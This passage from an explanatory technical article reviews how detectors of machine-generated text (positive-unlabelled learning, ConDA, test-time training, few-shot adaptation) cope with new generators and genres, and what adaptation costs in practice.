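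The PU detector recognised human text stably but was worse than the ordinary detector at catching machine text, so some of its advantage could come from labelling more sentences as human. Ren and colleagues suggest that a detector may need some labelled human writing to do well on both classes.

Drift also distorts estimates of how much people use language models. A popular statistical method by Weixin Liang and colleagues estimates the share of machine-generated text in a collection. When calibrated on 2010 data, it attributed 2.3% of human-written sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020 to machines, though both figures should have been zero.

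The same problem may affect current estimates. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on 2020 text and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The growth in machine text estimated with the ordinary detectors was more than three times the PU estimate. Nobody knows the true figure, but Pangram's estimate was close to the PU estimate.

### ConDA as a test-time method

ConDA also trains on unlabelled text from its target, so a developer could rerun it whenever a new generator appears. Ren and colleagues tested ConDA on their arXiv abstracts, with the same labelled and unlabelled sets they used for PNU. They used DistilBERT instead of RoBERTa and made the altered copies by randomly dropping 20% of the tokens instead of replacing words with synonyms.

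ConDA worked well on its target generator but poorly on generators it wasn't trained on, so it doesn't seem to find traits that all machine text shares. The good results on the target independently support the original paper, which tested much older generators and used news rather than scientific text.

As on TuringBench, though, the source and the target had the same kind of human text, which makes alignment easier.

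### New genres

Ren and colleagues also tested topic shift on RAID, using five randomly chosen pairs of genres. Every detector identified at least 98% of the machine texts from the new genre, so the table shows only how many human texts each detector correctly labeled as human, and its AUROC.

| Change of genre | Human texts passed, ordinary | Human texts passed, PU | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, PU |
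|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts to news | 13% | 14% | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Books to abstracts | 24% | 67% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| News to recipes | 10% | 65% | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Reddit to reviews | 12% | 66% | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Reviews to Reddit | 11% | 13% | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Adaptation improved the ranking for every pair, but even the best of these detectors wrongly flagged a third of the human texts. On news and Reddit posts, the adapted detectors wrongly flagged nearly nine in ten human texts, which makes them unusable at that threshold.

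Ren and colleagues attribute the high detection rates to the larger amount of machine text in the data. The design of the test probably matters too, because its unlabelled sets combined machine texts from the new genre with human texts from the old one. A detector adapted from abstracts to news therefore never trained on human-written news, and could separate the two classes partly by genre.

A real batch of news would include human articles, but the procedure would tend to classify them as machine-generated because they differ from the known human abstracts. The developer needs known human texts from the new genre. With those, the task is again one of generator shift, which the method handles well. Even a few could correct the threshold, which the AUROC scores suggest would help a lot.

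### Self-training and a few labels

Other methods adapt a detector using its own predictions. They either retrain it on its most confident predictions as if these were true labels, called pseudo-labels, or adjust it to make its predictions more certain. *Test-Time Curriculum for Open-Set AIGC Detection* (2026), which deals with machine-generated images, warns that unfamiliar generators can bias the pseudo-labels and make adaptation unstable. Its method starts with equal numbers of reliable examples from each class and gradually adds harder ones.

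Text detectors would be especially prone to this problem under topic shift. In the MAGE experiment of *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, 99.4% of the predictions on unseen genres were below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 69% of those were correct. Keeping only the confident predictions would remove almost nothing, and nearly a third of the pseudo-labels would be wrong. Positive-unlabelled learning is safer here because it uses texts known to be human as labelled examples of one class.

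Test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues introduced for images in 2020, uses no pseudo-labels. In Ren and colleagues' version, one encoder feeds both a classifier that labels text as human or machine and a second output that predicts hidden words. Before classifying each group of incoming texts, the program updates the encoder to predict hidden words in them, which adapts it to their style without any labels. A group can be as small as two abstracts. Ren and colleagues tested the method only on machine text designed to evade detection, where both it and positive-unlabelled learning performed much better than ordinary detectors.

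Another option is to adapt the detector using a few labelled texts. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* trains a detector on nine MAGE genres so that it can adjust quickly, then adapts it to the tenth with ten human and ten machine texts. The table gives averages over the ten genres.

| Detector | AUROC | Machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 0.934 | 58.8% |
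| Adapted with 20 labelled texts | 0.938 | 62.5% |
| Both combined | 0.947 | 69.0% |

Varying the number of texts per class from 5 to 50 made almost no difference in a related test on question-and-answer data, so the gain seems to come mainly from the preparation rather than the new labels.

The combined detector averages the two scores but gives the ordinary detector's score more weight when it is close to 0 or 1. If the ordinary detector gives a human text a score of 0.95, that score's weight is 0.9, so the combined score is at least 0.855 whatever the adapted detector gives. The 60.4% of human texts that scored 0.95 or more would therefore all remain above a threshold of 0.5. Combining the detectors ranks the texts better, but the developer still has to set a new threshold using human texts from the genre.

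Extra labelled data helped much more on FAID's three-class benchmark. A RoBERTa detector trained on academic writing was 72.7% accurate on English-test essays, and 91.5% accurate after further training on the benchmark's labelled validation essays. *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2024) studies a related problem, in which a detector that identifies which model generated a text has to learn to recognise one or two new models from limited data.

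### What adaptation costs

Adapting takes little computing. Ren and colleagues ran all their experiments on new generators in the arXiv abstracts in 30 hours on one graphics card. A bigger obstacle is that adapting requires a batch of texts. A conference has thousands of submissions, but a teacher may have only one suspicious essay. A company could pool texts from all its customers, but the pool would mix many genres, and the detector might mistake a rare genre for an unfamiliar generator.

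The batch also has to contain enough machine text. In one experiment, a small amount among 5,000 human sentences was enough for the adapted detector to do substantially better than an ordinary one. But a very low share of machine text is difficult to handle in a small batch. If machines had written only 2 of the journal's 100 abstracts, chance alone would typically shift the estimate in step 2 by about five texts. If the estimate were 93 human texts instead of 98, the procedure would treat seven texts as machine-written during training, though people had written at least five of them.

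Adaptation also makes the verdict on one writer depend on what other people submitted. The same essay might be judged human-written in one batch and machine-generated in another, which would be hard to justify to a student accused of cheating. An institution would at least have to keep the adapted detector and its training batch so that someone could check the result. Estimating the share of machine text in a whole collection avoids this problem, and Ren and colleagues used their detectors on texts of unknown origin only to make such estimates.

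Adapting detectors to new generators requires reference text known to be human-written, which is the hardest requirement to meet over time. The safest supply ends in 2022. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* uses only peer reviews from before ChatGPT for this reason, and Epoch AI's human passages are also from before 2022. Their false-positive rates were therefore measured on older writing and may be too low for what people write now. Paying people to write new text would not fully solve this because, as Ren and colleagues point out, paid writing differs from other human writing.

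Using machine text as the anchor, as in the 2010 experiment, avoids the shortage, but then the machine text in the batch has to resemble the known machine text. In practice, generators and human writing change at the same time, so neither class is a fully reliable anchor. Ren and colleagues did not test both changes together.
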